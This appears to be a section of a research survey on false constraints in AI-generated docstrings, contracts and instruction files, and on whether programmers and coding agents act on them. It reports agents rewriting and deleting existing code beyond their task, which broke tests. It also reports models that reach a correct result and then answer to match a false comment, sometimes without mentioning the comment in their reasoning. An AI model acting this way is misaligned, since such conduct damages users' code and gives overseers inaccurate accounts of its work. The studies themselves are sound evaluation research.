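An error rate of 2% per path claim seems to contradict a rate of 20% for GPT-4's comments. But a comment contains several claims, and a single false one makes the comment inaccurate. Suppose a document has n claims, each of which is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. All of them are right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

probability of at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

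With p = 2% and n = 10, this is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Longer documents fare worse:

| Error rate per claim | 5 claims | 10 claims | 50 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2% | 5% | 22% |
| 2% | 10% | 18% | 64% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 92% |

The formula can also convert an error rate per comment into a rate per claim. If each of GPT-4's comments had contained ten claims, a 20% error rate per comment would mean a rate of 1 − 0.8^(1/10), or 2.2%, per claim. With five claims per comment, it would be 4.4%. Kang and colleagues did not count the claims, so the true figure is unknown. The two results are compatible, but the exact match with the 2.2% for paths is a coincidence.

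Errors are rarely independent. A model that misreads a method may write three false sentences about it, and one renamed folder can invalidate a dozen paths. At a given error rate, clustering means that fewer documents contain errors, but each affected document contains more of them. If each document makes ten claims and 2% of all claims are wrong, the share of documents with an error could be anywhere from 2% (if every claim in an affected document is wrong) to 20% (if no document has more than one error).

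Missing paths were somewhat clustered in certain projects. The median project had nine path claims. If each claim has a 5.3% chance of naming a missing path, the formula predicts at least one missing path in 39% of projects, but Ghimire and Damian found one in only 28%. The comparison is rough because the number of claims varied a lot between projects.

A long document is likely to be free of errors only if the error rate per claim is very low. A manual with 50 independent claims, for example, has a 95% chance of being error-free if the rate is about 0.1%, roughly a twentieth of the estimated rate for paths.

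### Formal contracts

Formal contracts give the clearest available measure of errors in preconditions, though a docstring writer works under different conditions. A contract states its preconditions and guarantees as expressions that a computer can evaluate, so researchers can ask a model for one, compare it with a reference and see exactly which part is wrong. With prose, someone must interpret each sentence before judging whether it is true.

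Richter and Wehrheim (2025) call this task NL2Contract in *Beyond Postconditions*. They tested models on 164 short Python problems, 92 of which had preconditions beyond the input's type. The models saw each function's name, parameters and docstring, but not its code. Richter and Wehrheim call a contract sound if every input that satisfies its precondition is valid and the correct reference program keeps the contract's guarantee on all those inputs. These conditions are the two implications in the rule for safe documents, with the reference program in place of the code.

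A tool called CrossHair tested each contract for soundness by searching for a counterexample for up to 60 seconds. If it found none, the contract counted as sound, so a few unsound ones may have been counted as sound too. On the first attempt, 81.1% of the contracts from GPT-5 (the chat version) were sound, compared with 72.8% for GPT-4o and 66.7% for CodeQwen 2.5, a smaller model with downloadable weights.

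Between 10.4% and 12.4% of all contracts failed because the precondition admitted invalid inputs. Guarantees failed more often. When Richter and Wehrheim added the correct precondition to every contract, 16% to 29% were still unsound, meaning they contained a guarantee that the correct program did not satisfy. Some of these failures may be Python coding errors rather than misunderstandings, but this range is the closest thing to a measured rate of invented guarantees.

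A guarantee can also fail because the reference program is wrong. In an example from a second set of programs, a function approximates a square root to within a tolerance `eps`. The generated contract guaranteed an error of less than `eps`, but the reference program ensured only an error of at most `eps`. For the square root of 2 with a tolerance of 0.25, the program returns 1.5, whose square is 2.25, exactly 0.25 too high. Richter and Wehrheim considered the contract a correct reading of the description and reported the inconsistency to the collection's developers.

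The prompt made a large difference. When an older prompt asked only for guarantees, the models mostly left out the preconditions, and just 11.5% to 13.4% of the contracts were sound. Models in Usman's experiments invented content to fill a required field, whereas these models omitted content that no field asked for. A documentation template that asks for preconditions may therefore lead models to invent some, but it can also keep them from leaving out real ones.

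A soundness check can miss an invented precondition. If a model writes that the list passed to `findMax` must be sorted, the contract can still pass, because every sorted list is a valid input. A precondition that no input satisfies would make any contract sound. To count invented preconditions, researchers also have to check whether the contract rejects inputs that it should accept.

Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERINA*, did this for ten models on 189 tasks in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. They compared each generated contract with a reference contract on valid and invalid test cases. Their results cover all four mistakes that a document can make about a contract, as shares of all attempts:

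| Mistake | Range over ten models | OpenAI o3 | Claude Opus 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precondition invented or too strict | 0–2.3% | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| Precondition omitted or too loose | 0.8–11.8% | 9.6% | 3.3% |
| Guarantee invented or too strong | 0–3.6% | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Guarantee omitted or too weak | 0.6–4.6% | 1.8% | 2.5% |

Every model omitted or weakened preconditions more often than it invented them or made them too strict. In one task, the description specified that two lists had no repeated numbers and that the first was a subset of the second, but OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the precondition `True`, which accepts any input. In the printed cases, invented or overly strict preconditions usually got only a detail wrong. For example, o4-mini required `k` to be less than the number of distinct elements, although the description also allowed it to be equal. Checking only for invented constraints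 would miss most of these models' precondition errors.

The percentages in the table are low partly because many attempts never reached the comparison. For o3, 23% of the guarantees did not compile, and Ye and colleagues could not reach a verdict on another 15% to 18%. This is also why o3, the best model, produced a fully correct contract in only 52.3% of attempts. Lean is much rarer in training data than Python, so the failures to compile are weak evidence of how often generated documentation is wrong.

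Invented guarantees were far less common in Ye and colleagues' study than in the NL2Contract experiment. Besides the lost attempts, differences in method may explain some of this gap. Ye and colleagues rewrote the task descriptions to remove ambiguity and looked for errors on prepared test cases, while the NL2Contract experiment used CrossHair to search for inputs that would break a guarantee.

Newer models with better tools make fewer of these mistakes. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026) combined Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on 110 programs in Dafny, a language whose built-in verifier tries to prove that code fulfils its contract. The models were given the code, a comment describing its purpose and some tests, and they tried again whenever the verifier reported an error. They succeeded on 108 programs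 within eight attempts, and for 106 of the 110 the contract was logically equivalent to an expert's.

Of the other four contracts, three had a precondition that was too weak and one had a guarantee that was too strong. All four were consistent with the code. For example, the model left out one function's requirement that the array be non-empty, but the code handles empty arrays safely. In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an overly strong guarantee for a search function. The description says the function returns *an* index where a value occurs, but the model guaranteed the first such index, which is what the code happens to return. Code that relies on this guarantee could break if someone rewrites the search to return a different index.

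These four cases are errors about what the developer meant. Errors about what the code does were unlikely to remain, because the verifier rejects any guarantee it cannot prove. The 3.6% error rate therefore describes contracts after repeated checking, which a first draft of a docstring doesn't get. Only 47% of the programs passed the verifier at the first attempt, but that figure doesn't show how often the first contracts were wrong, since many programs also needed proof hints and could fail even with a correct contract.

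The newest models that any of these studies evaluated by name are Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, released at the end of 2025. None of the studies isolates false constraints in ordinary docstrings, runbooks or instruction files written by current frontier models. The rates for older models probably overstate how often a current model is wrong about code it can read in full. There is less reason to expect a large improvement on limits and intentions that nobody wrote down, because a more capable model still has no record of them to read.

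## Do programmers notice a false constraint, and do bugs follow?

Some false constraints will reach readers, so it matters whether programmers notice them. In the closest controlled experiment, programmers missed about half of the false guarantees they saw, even with the code right beside them. The evidence that such misses lead to bugs comes from comments in older projects, and consists of a few well-documented cases and some statistics that are hard to interpret.

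### False guarantees beside the code

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) gave ten items each to 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers. Each item showed a short function, its docstring and an assertion, written by an old OpenAI model, about the function's result. An assertion is a guarantee written as a line of code that stops the program with an error if a condition is false. The programmers had to assume that the function was correct, judge whether the assertion was true of it and rate their confidence.

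The collection contained 26 functions, each with one correct and one incorrect assertion. One function, `common`, takes two lists and returns the numbers that occur in both, sorted and without repeats. The incorrect assertion looks plausible, but it can reject a correct result when the first list contains repeats. For [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1], but the assertion compares this with [1, 1] and fails. Of the programmers who saw the correct assertion for `common`, 92% accepted it, but only 10% of those who saw the incorrect one rejected it.

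Across all the functions, programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether or not the assertion was correct, and whether or not they judged it correctly. They spent an average of 123 seconds on the incorrect assertions they caught and 97 seconds on those they accepted. Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that experience, skill in Python or use of language models made programmers more accurate.

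The gap varied by function. For `match_parens`, 82% of readers rejected the incorrect assertion but only 18% accepted the correct one. Each figure for a single function is based on about a dozen readers.

Half of the assertions in the experiment were false, far more than in ordinary documentation. Suppose a reader with the same success rates checks 1,000 statements, 20 of them false (about the rate that Ghimire and Damian estimated for file paths). The reader would catch about 10 of the false statements but would also object to about 256 of the 980 true ones, so fewer than 4% of the objections would be right. In practice, a reader who expects few errors would probably object less often and miss more false statements.

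### Comments that add or omit a constraint

Most items also had a comment explaining the assertion. Kaufman and colleagues varied how well the comment matched the assertion. These are the versions for the correct assertion about `common`, with the average response time for each type of comment across all the functions:

| Comment | Relation to the assertion | Example for `common` | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
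| Exact | Same meaning | The numbers are in both lists, sorted, without repeats | 115 s |
| Over-specified | Adds a constraint | As above, and each number occurs exactly once in both lists | 110 s |
| Under-specified | Omits a constraint | The numbers are in both lists and sorted | 112 s |
| Incorrect | Adds one and omits others | The result contains all the numbers that the lists share | 105 s |
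| None | – | – | 94 s |

Kaufman and colleagues predicted that comments would help, but programmers were not significantly more accurate with a comment than without one, even when the comment was exact. An exact comment on an incorrect assertion is the closest match to a hallucinated constraint in a docstring, because it states a false guarantee in plain English. There is no separate accuracy figure for that combination. However, the effect of comments did not differ between correct and incorrect assertions, so reading the false guarantee in English as well as in code does not seem to have helped much. With only about 70 answers for each combination of assertion and comment, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

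For over-specified comments, Kaufman and colleagues report response time but not accuracy, so we don't know whether an added constraint made the programmers' judgments worse. The category is also broader than hallucinated constraints, because it describes how a comment fits the assertion rather than the function. The over-specified comment in the table is false of the function too, because `common` returns 1 for the lists above even though 1 occurs twice in the first. But a comment can also add something true that the assertion leaves out. The "incorrect" comment in the table does this, because `common` does return all the shared numbers.

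Under-specified comments had the clearest effect. The odds of a right answer were 42% lower with them than with exact comments. Compared with having no comment, average confidence was higher (4.25 against 3.99) and accuracy was lower (54% against 63%), although the difference in accuracy may be due to chance. A comment that skips the faulty part of an assertion may draw attention away from it. The comparison with exact comments was only just significant (p = 0.037), and Kaufman and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons, so the result needs repeating.

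### How programmers judge a guarantee

Ten more programmers worked through five items each while thinking aloud. In 31 of the 50 cases, they read the docstring or comment first and then looked at the code to confirm it. Kaufman and colleagues identified five ways of judging an assertion: comparing it with the function part by part, following the data through it, trying an example that passes, trying an example that fails, and intuition.

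Comparing an assertion with the docstring part by part works well when a requirement is missing. One participant noticed immediately that an assertion lacked the condition that all the inputs be integers. It works less well for `common`, where the incorrect assertion seems to have a part for every phrase in the docstring, and the error appears only when someone tries a list with a repeated number. Participants used failing examples in 18 of the 29 cases where they rejected an assertion, but in 14 of those 18 they already suspected an error and wanted to confirm it.

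Participants did worst when they used intuition. It played a part in 12 answers, including 7 of the 11 wrong ones. One participant accepted an assertion with the words "maybe I'm missing some subtle detail, but it sounds correct".

The form of a guarantee may also matter. In an exploratory analysis of the main experiment, programmers were better at judging assertions that checked a type or an arithmetic equality, and somewhat worse at judging assertions of the form "if A, then B". The false comment about the Gamma function has this form. To check it, a reader has to find the line that handles non-positive values of `a` and work out what happens there.

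It is hard to say how far these results apply to docstrings. English sentences may be easier to judge than dense Python assertions. But the participants also had advantages that ordinary readers lack. The functions were short, each had a separate description of what it should do, and the participants knew to look for errors. People often consult a generated docstring to avoid reading the code, and they may have no other description to compare it with. Kaufman and colleagues expect their results to hold for assertions from newer models, since they tested people rather than models, and they expect more complex code to make the problem worse.

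### Who reads generated text before a merge?

Reviewers can catch a false constraint only if they look at the text. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by coding agents and found that 61% had no recorded review, 23% had only AI reviewers, and 16% had at least one human reviewer.

In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, people reviewed 30% of the agents' and 31% of the people's, so they don't seem to neglect agents' work in particular. But about a quarter of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, for example to fix a failed check, compared with less than 2% on people's pull requests. Many of the other comments may not have involved much checking either, since Duma and colleagues counted remarks such as "thanks" in the same category as detailed criticism.

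Documentation written by AI agents can enter a project very quickly. In *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, De Michele and Tantithamthavorn (2026) studied agents' pull requests that changed code. Half of the merged ones that also changed documentation were merged within 40 seconds of being opened. That is too little time for anyone to check a page of documentation against code, but the developer may have read the text in the coding tool before opening the pull request, and much of the merging was automatic.

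People also seem to change little of what agents write. For *Who Writes the Docs in SE 3.0?*, Yamasaki, Joshua and colleagues (2026) collected 1,478 documentation-related pull requests by agents. They found 119 files in which a person's edit followed an agent's, and in 41 of these (34%) the person deleted nothing. This is weak evidence of poor checking, because someone who reads a correct text carefully also has nothing to delete. Yamasaki and colleagues did not examine review comments or whether the documentation was true.

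Other researchers have found signs of closer attention. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarises a study of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. It also cites Haider and Zimmermann, who found that reviewers of agents' pull requests frequently raised concerns about documentation. But none of these studies measured how often a reviewer compared a stated constraint with the code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly observes that researchers across the field know much more about recorded review activity than about how individual reviewers judge a change.

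### Two false constraints in Mozilla

A programmer can believe a false constraint without acting on it. *iComment* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2007), a paper about a tool that compares comments with code, describes two cases in which programmers did act on one. Both come from Mozilla, the project behind the Firefox browser.

A C++ program that reserves a block of memory must later release it with the matching operation, and a mismatch can crash the program or corrupt its data. In one case, memory from the function `PR_strdup` had to be released with `PR_free`, but the function's comment specified `delete[]`. Someone followed this instruction in another file and created a bug. In a companion paper, Tan, Yuan and Zhou report that the next version of the file called `PR_free` and that the developers also corrected the comment.

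In the earlier `findMax` example, a caller who obeyed the invented precondition only sorted a list unnecessarily. Here the invented requirement replaced a real one, so obeying it was a mistake. In the notation of the rule for safe documents, P′ does not imply P.

The other case is a false guarantee. According to the comment on `PR_Write`, which sends data over a connection, the program waits inside the function until all the data is written. This depends on how the program has set up the connection. In nonblocking mode, according to Mozilla's notes, the function may return after sending only part of the data. Suppose a program passes 10,000 bytes and the connection accepts 4,000. A programmer who trusts the comment has no reason to check how many bytes were sent, and the other 6,000 are lost.

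Seven other functions had similar comments. The developer who reported the problem wrote that many colleagues had concluded that the functions always wait, and that "some very wrong code" had resulted.

These cases are the most direct evidence that false constraints cause bugs, because developers who knew the code traced the errors back to the comments. They date from long before language models wrote comments, but a programmer who follows a false instruction makes the same mistake whoever wrote it. The cases don't show how common such bugs are. Tan and colleagues found the comments about waiting by searching Mozilla's bug reports by hand, which finds only cases where someone had already connected the bug to the comment. They also counted at least 62 bug reports in FreeBSD, an operating system, that were solely about wrong or confusing comments. Developers thought these comments worth reporting,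 but the count doesn't show how many had misled anyone.

### Inconsistent comments and bugs in Apache projects

In *Investigating the Impact of Code Comment Inconsistency on Bug Introducing*, Radmanesh, Imani and colleagues (2024) used the histories of open-source projects to estimate how often bugs go together with bad comments. They prepared data from 32 Java projects of the Apache Software Foundation but analyzed only eight because of the cost of running a language model.

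Radmanesh and colleagues searched each project for commits (recorded changes to the code) that fixed a bug. They then used an algorithm called SZZ to trace the repaired lines back to the commits that had introduced them. They sampled these bug-introducing commits and an equal number of other commits, compared each sampled commit with every commit from the previous seven days, and picked out the methods that differed. For each such method, they used GPT-3.5 to judge whether the comment in the sampled commit matched the code.

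Of the methods with an inconsistent comment, 60% came from a bug-introducing commit, compared with 50% of the methods with a consistent one. Expressed as odds, that is 60 to 40 against 50 to 50, a ratio of about 1.5. The percentages depend on the decision to sample equal numbers of both kinds of commit, but the odds ratio doesn't. The association was weaker when the earlier version of the method was older:

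| Age of the earlier version | Odds ratio, all projects | Range over the eight projects |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 days | 1.52 | 0.72–2.68 |
| Up to 14 days | 1.14 | 0.73–2.02 |
| Second week only | 0.95 | 0.30–2.84 |

A ratio of 1 would mean no association. Another set of totals in the paper gives 1.42 rather than 1.52 for the seven-day window. The seven-day totals cover about 76,500 pairs of method versions, but there are far fewer independent observations, because one large commit can contribute many pairs. The sampling rule that Radmanesh and colleagues describe implies at most about 1,100 commits, and they give no margin of error that accounts for pairs from the same commit.

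Radmanesh and colleagues conclude that inconsistent comments contribute to bugs and that the risk is highest soon after the inconsistency appears. But a comment can mislead a programmer only if it is already wrong when the programmer reads it, and their method doesn't establish that it was. They compared the comment with the code as it stood after the bug-introducing commit. Suppose a comment correctly promises a sorted list, and a programmer accidentally deletes the line that sorts it. The comment matches the old code but not the new code, so the researchers would count it as outdated, even though the comment is right and the bug caused the inconsistency.

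Haste could also produce the association, because a developer who rushes a change may both forget to update the comment and introduce a bug. The decline with time fits this explanation at least as well as it fits misleading comments. A bug and an outdated comment from the same rushed edit appear together, whereas a false comment can mislead people for as long as it stays in the file. But the decline does not rule out that misleading comments cause bugs, because developers may often return to code that has just changed.

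The detector, a fine-tuned model, adds further uncertainty. On a test set of 1,000 hand-checked examples, half of them inconsistent, 94% of the model's alarms were right, and it found 83% of the inconsistencies. Radmanesh and colleagues had no correct labels for the Apache methods, so the model's accuracy on them is unknown. Random errors would tend to hide a real association. But if the model raised more false alarms on complicated methods, which probably also contain more bugs, its errors could create or exaggerate an association.

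The size of a change can distort such comparisons even more. In the study by De Michele and Tantithamthavorn, agents' pull requests that updated documentation were followed by 79% more bug fixes to the same files within 30 days than those that did not. But the pull requests with documentation were also 3.9 times as large, so later fixes had many more files to touch. The difference therefore does not show that documentation makes software worse.

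The result reversed when De Michele and Tantithamthavorn compared individual code files instead. A bug fix followed within 30 days for 15.3% of the files changed without a documentation update and 14.1% of those changed with one. They suggest hurried edits as one possible explanation for the remaining difference. They recorded only whether a pull request changed any documentation file, so some files without an update may not have needed one, and some updates may have been false.

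## Do coding agents act on false statements?

In several experiments, models followed a false statement even though they could see the code that contradicted it. One agent usually pointed out the conflict before following the statement. The evidence so far is discouraging because coding agents can open the code behind a statement and often run it, which might be expected to help them catch false constraints more reliably than people do. The amount of harm depended mainly on whether the task relied on the statement and whether acting on it produced a visible error.

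### False comments beside the code

*CODECRASH* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 language models that could read code but not run it. Each question gave the model a short Python function and an input, and asked what the function would return. The 1,279 questions came from two existing collections: CRUXEval, whose functions were written by a model, and LiveCodeBench, whose functions are people's solutions to programming puzzles. Lam and colleagues removed every comment to get a baseline, then inserted false ones, which didn't change what the code returned.

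Some of the false comments described individual parts of a function. GPT-4o wrote generic false comments for eight kinds of code, such as loops and return statements, and Lam and colleagues kept the ones that were clearly wrong. For example, they inserted "All input parameters are optional", an invented constraint, into a function that requires all three of its inputs. In a separate test, they inserted a plausible but wrong result, which is in effect a false guarantee for one particular input. One such comment was "The return value is 3" for a call that returns 2.

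The table gives the average loss of accuracy in percentage points. The models either answered immediately or first worked through the code step by step.

| False comment | At once, CRUXEval | At once, LiveCodeBench | Step by step, CRUXEval | Step by step, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About parts of the code | 12.0 | 16.0 | 9.6 | 13.4 |
| Wrong return value | 7.1 | 17.8 | 4.0 | 5.5 |

Working step by step helped most when the comment gave a wrong return value, perhaps because the model could then compare the comment with its own result. But the model didn't always answer with that result. One function returns the length of the longest stretch of a list in which the numbers go up by one, down by one, up by one and so on. For the list [2, 3, 4, 3, 4] the answer is 4, because the last four numbers fit the pattern. The inserted comment gave the return value as 3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet,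 an Anthropic model from 2024, went through the list correctly and recorded that the variable `ans` had reached 4. It then wrote "Final value of ans is 3" and answered 3. Without the comment, it went through the same steps and answered 4.

GPT-4o made a similar mistake with a function that fills a dictionary, a table of names and values. A comment described the function as "hardcoded to output an empty dictionary". GPT-4o traced the correct contents, then concluded that the step filling the dictionary has no effect. It never mentioned the comments in its written reasoning, so a reader would have had trouble finding the cause of the mistake.

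Telling a model to ignore comments only partly worked. Working step by step on LiveCodeBench, DeepSeek-V3 answered 92% of the questions correctly when the code had no comments and 70% when it had false ones. An instruction to ignore everything except the code raised its accuracy to 82%. When models answered immediately, the same instruction made almost no difference.

Lam and colleagues also tested three models trained to reason at length before answering. Comments about parts of the code lowered these models' scores by 3 to 12 points. The effect of the wrong return value varied widely. On LiveCodeBench, it lowered DeepSeek-R1's score by less than one point, but it lowered the score of OpenAI's o3-mini from 99% to 79% at the low reasoning setting and from 100% to 72% at the high one. Extra reasoning evidently made o3-mini easier to mislead. The third model, QwQ-32B, mostly resisted the comments,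 but its reasoning ran out of control on four of 479 questions. On one of them, it calculated the right answer, −1, several times, then looked for a calculation that would produce the comment's value, 12, and ended by writing "Hmm" more than 12,000 times.

A false comment doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. When Lam and colleagues reversed the task, asking for an input that would produce a given output, false comments about parts of the code slightly raised the average score of models that answered at once. In that version, many inputs are valid. In one case, GPT-4o accepted the false claim that most of the operations had no effect and gave an input that avoided them, which happened to be correct.

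These models are all old, and newer ones should trace short functions more reliably. The comments about parts of the code were also much denser than errors in real documentation, and in a separate test the losses grew with the number of comments, so one hallucinated constraint in a long file would probably do less damage. But a single false claim about the return value was enough to override a correct calculation.

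### Comments as a guide to new code

Training models to disregard comments would be a poor remedy, because sometimes the comment is right and the code is wrong. *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (Vitale, Guglielmi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that, according to its comment, empties a queue and notifies nearby devices of the change. The code emptied the queue but lacked the line that sends the notification. Without the comment, neither a person nor a model could tell that anything was missing.

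Vitale and colleagues trained two small code models to repair faulty Java methods. Fewer than 20% of the methods had comments, so the team used GPT-3.5 to write five per method, including one on properties such as preconditions and guarantees. Models given comments during both training and repair were up to three times as accurate as models without comments.

This is a best case, because GPT-3.5 wrote the comments from the repaired version of each method. Vitale and colleagues did this to simulate a well-documented project, but the comments could also reveal what the repair should achieve. Someone with an unsolved bug has only the faulty version, and Zhao and colleagues found that documentation generated from faulty code can state the bug as a rule. In one of the two models, the comments on properties and usage also had the least influence on the repair.

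*Talking to Itself While Coding* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect of such guidance when it is wrong. Three strong models solved LiveCodeBench problems and began each solution with a block of comments describing their approach. Pan and colleagues copied this block to the start of a weaker model's answer and let that model write the rest. Comments from correct solutions raised the success rate of four weaker models by an average of 17.2 percentage points.

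A language model then introduced one error into each correct block of comments, by changing either the name of the algorithm or one key step. Length and tone stayed the same, and on average only 2.3 of about ten lines changed. The four weaker models solved an average of 49% of the problems without comments. With comments from one source, they solved 67% when the comments were correct and 48% when they were altered. One error thus cancelled the benefit of the rest of the block, though most of the models did little worse than they had without comments.

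Comments from failed solutions also gave no reliable gain, but this evidence is weaker because the strong models had failed on the hardest problems. The weaker models rarely solved those problems, regardless of the comments they received.

Comments written for a different problem caused the largest loss, lowering the success rate by 20.8 points. Random text of the same length lowered it by 17.9 points, so most of the damage seems to come from having irrelevant text in place of a plan rather than from false information. The difference of about three points suggests that the models partly followed the wrong plan, since random text contains none. Most of the losses were on easy problems, which the models could often have solved without help.

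### Instructions that contradict the code

The agent's software inserts an instruction file into the conversation as an instruction, whereas code and its comments arrive as tool output when the agent opens a file. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output so that text hidden in a web page can't take control of an agent. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, argue that the same ranking makes agents prefer an outdated line in an instruction file to the code that contradicts it.

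Researchers built 40 small Python projects to test this. In each project, the instruction file required one convention and all the existing code followed another. The file might call for `print` to report progress, while every module used `logging`, Python's standard system for recording messages. Some conventions were matters of style, but others determined how the program stored amounts of money or signalled errors. Each convention appeared in the file in some projects and in the code in others, so that a model's own preferences could not explain the result.

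Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, and OpenAI's Codex CLI, running GPT-6 Sol, then added a feature to each project. Each feature involved four or five choices between the file's convention and the code's. Of 720 choices, 649 (90.1%) followed the file and 4.2% followed the code.

Claude Code mentioned the conflict between the instruction file and the existing code in its final reply in 79 of 80 runs, but 86% of its choices in those runs still followed the file. In one reply, it listed existing modules that "go against CLAUDE.md", as if the code were wrong. Codex CLI mentioned the conflict in only two of 80 runs. In 20 runs, it rewrote existing code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines from nine files. Xu and Wu then restored the projects' original tests, which failed in 17 of those 20 runs.

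Claude Code followed the file less often in two areas, doing so in fewer than half of its choices about money and about how a program reads its configuration. It may be more careful when a rule could cause a real error, but Codex CLI showed no such caution.

Xu and Wu added a sentence to the user's instruction file telling the agent to follow the existing code when documentation and code disagree and to report every inconsistency. This raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. Both agents stopped rewriting existing code, and the tests passed in every run.

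But following the instruction file isn't always a mistake. Xu and Wu tested only projects in which the code was supposed to be right, whereas a real team may write a rule because it wants to change the code. Ghimire and Damian found one such rule, which prohibited importing the MUI library. An agent given the extra sentence might keep importing it.

The experiment also does not rule out other explanations of why agents obey the file. The extra sentence was an instruction, so an agent that follows instructions for any reason would probably have followed it. A more direct test would present the same outdated line once as an instruction and once as tool output.

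Coding agents can do worse with a bad rule than with no rule. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues in which agents chose the better implementation in 100% of decisions when given a coding standard that matched the code, 33% when given no standard, and 0% when given a standard that prescribed a worse practice.

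### Commands and folders that no longer exist

Mehtiyev and colleagues themselves studied three lines that had become false in real projects. Each one had been correct until someone moved the files it referred to, and had then survived every later edit of the instruction file:

- In the Python project pyflow, the file gave `pytest tests/ifds` as the command for one group of tests, which had moved to another folder.
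- In cog, another Python project, it gave the wrong location for a piece of code.
- In aghub, written in the language Rust, it described how to add a component and placed the new code in a folder that no longer existed.

They created 22 tasks by planting small bugs in these projects and asked Claude Code to fix them, with either Claude Haiku 5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the model. For each task they prepared three versions of the instruction file, with the false line left in place, corrected or removed. Repeating every combination five or seven times gave 732 runs. The table shows how many runs used the outdated path:

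| Line | Left in place | Corrected | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Procedure | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Code location | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

The tasks explain much of the difference. An agent normally runs the tests after fixing a bug, so it nearly always needed the test command. No task required the file that the third line named, and the agents ignored that line even though they were working in the same part of the project. The procedure fell between these two cases. When a bug report described the problem vaguely, the agents used the outdated folder in 39 of 40 runs. When the report named the faulty function, Haiku used the folder in 4 of 20 runs and Sonnet in 12, although the report also gave Sonnet the correct location.

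In a quarter of the runs with the line about the procedure removed, the agents still guessed the old folder from the way the project was organised. A reader who found that path in a transcript could easily mistake it for something the agent had read.

The outdated test command often failed without obvious signs. The agents usually passed its output to a second command, such as `tail`, which prints only the last few lines. The system then reported that `tail` had succeeded, although the first command had found no tests to run. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the outdated command, its first check of the repair tested nothing. A line that gives an outdated command misinforms the agent about what the command does, and here it affected the step that should catch mistakes.

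Sonnet did eventually run real tests in all 40 runs. With the false lines in place, the agents as a group fixed the bug in 242 of 244 runs, about the same rate as with the other versions. The clearest harm was extra work. Sonnet needed about 7.8 tool calls per run with the outdated test command, compared with 5.8 with the correct one. Even this difference was no longer significant after Mehtiyev and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons.

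No agent repaired an instruction file in any of the 732 runs. Of the 133 runs that used an outdated path, only 21 ended with a report that mentioned the problem, and none of these reports suggested correcting the line. The task was to fix a bug, so the agents were arguably right to leave other files alone. But the next agent will read the same false line, and the developers may never learn about it.

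These results are reassuring only for the kind of error that Mehtiyev and colleagues studied. A missing folder eventually produces an error message, so the wrong path claims in instruction files, roughly 2% of all path claims, may mostly waste time. A false guarantee, such as the invented limit on `sendBatch`, may produce no error message.

### Are generated instruction files worth having?

Agents can write an instruction file themselves, usually with a built-in command that surveys the project. If agents follow such files closely, the quality of the files should affect the agents' work. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four models running in three coding agents. The agents attempted 300 tasks from SWE-bench and 138 new tasks from twelve less well-known Python projects whose developers had already added an instruction file.

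Files written by language models lowered the average success rate by 0.5% on SWE-bench and by 2% on the new tasks. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.87 and p = 0.37), so the files may have had no effect on success. They raised the average cost of a task by 20% and 23%, respectively. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4%. This change was not significant either, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones (p = 0.038).

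The agents used `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the instruction file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't, so they were not ignoring the files. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, which explains much of the extra cost.

Gloaguen and colleagues did not examine whether the statements in the files were true. Invented constraints might explain part of the gap between generated files and developers' files, but so might the developers' knowledge of things the code doesn't show. The small average effect is also weak evidence about the effect of any single false line, because a file can contain both a useful command and a harmful rule, and most tasks may depend on neither.

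*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found no measurable effect on success in 288 runs with Claude Code and Codex. With only 15 to 17 tasks per agent, the experiment had a more than 40% chance of missing even a 30-percentage-point difference.

The instruction file for opshin, a compiler, includes a one-line warning that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full set an average of 3.67 times per run without the file and 2.44 times with it, and spent less time overall with the file. Khatri noticed this pattern only afterwards, and it rests on a handful of tasks, so it could easily be chance. If the effect is real, an invented limit could do harm without breaking anything, because an agent that wrongly expects slow tests may run fewer of them.

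### False claims in an agent's own reasoning

An agent's own text can mislead it. Many current models write out their reasoning before each action, including claims about what the code does and what the task requires. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) checked such claims in 400 runs, in which four models with downloadable weights each attempted the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of realistic software problems. The newest model came out in September 2026.

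A language model extracted every claim that could be checked against the task description, the original code or a library's documentation, an average of 191 per run. An agent built on the same model then looked for evidence and judged each claim as supported, refuted or unresolved. It refuted 9.6%, or about 18 claims per run. The true share of false claims may be higher, because Wang and colleagues did not count unresolved claims as faulty.

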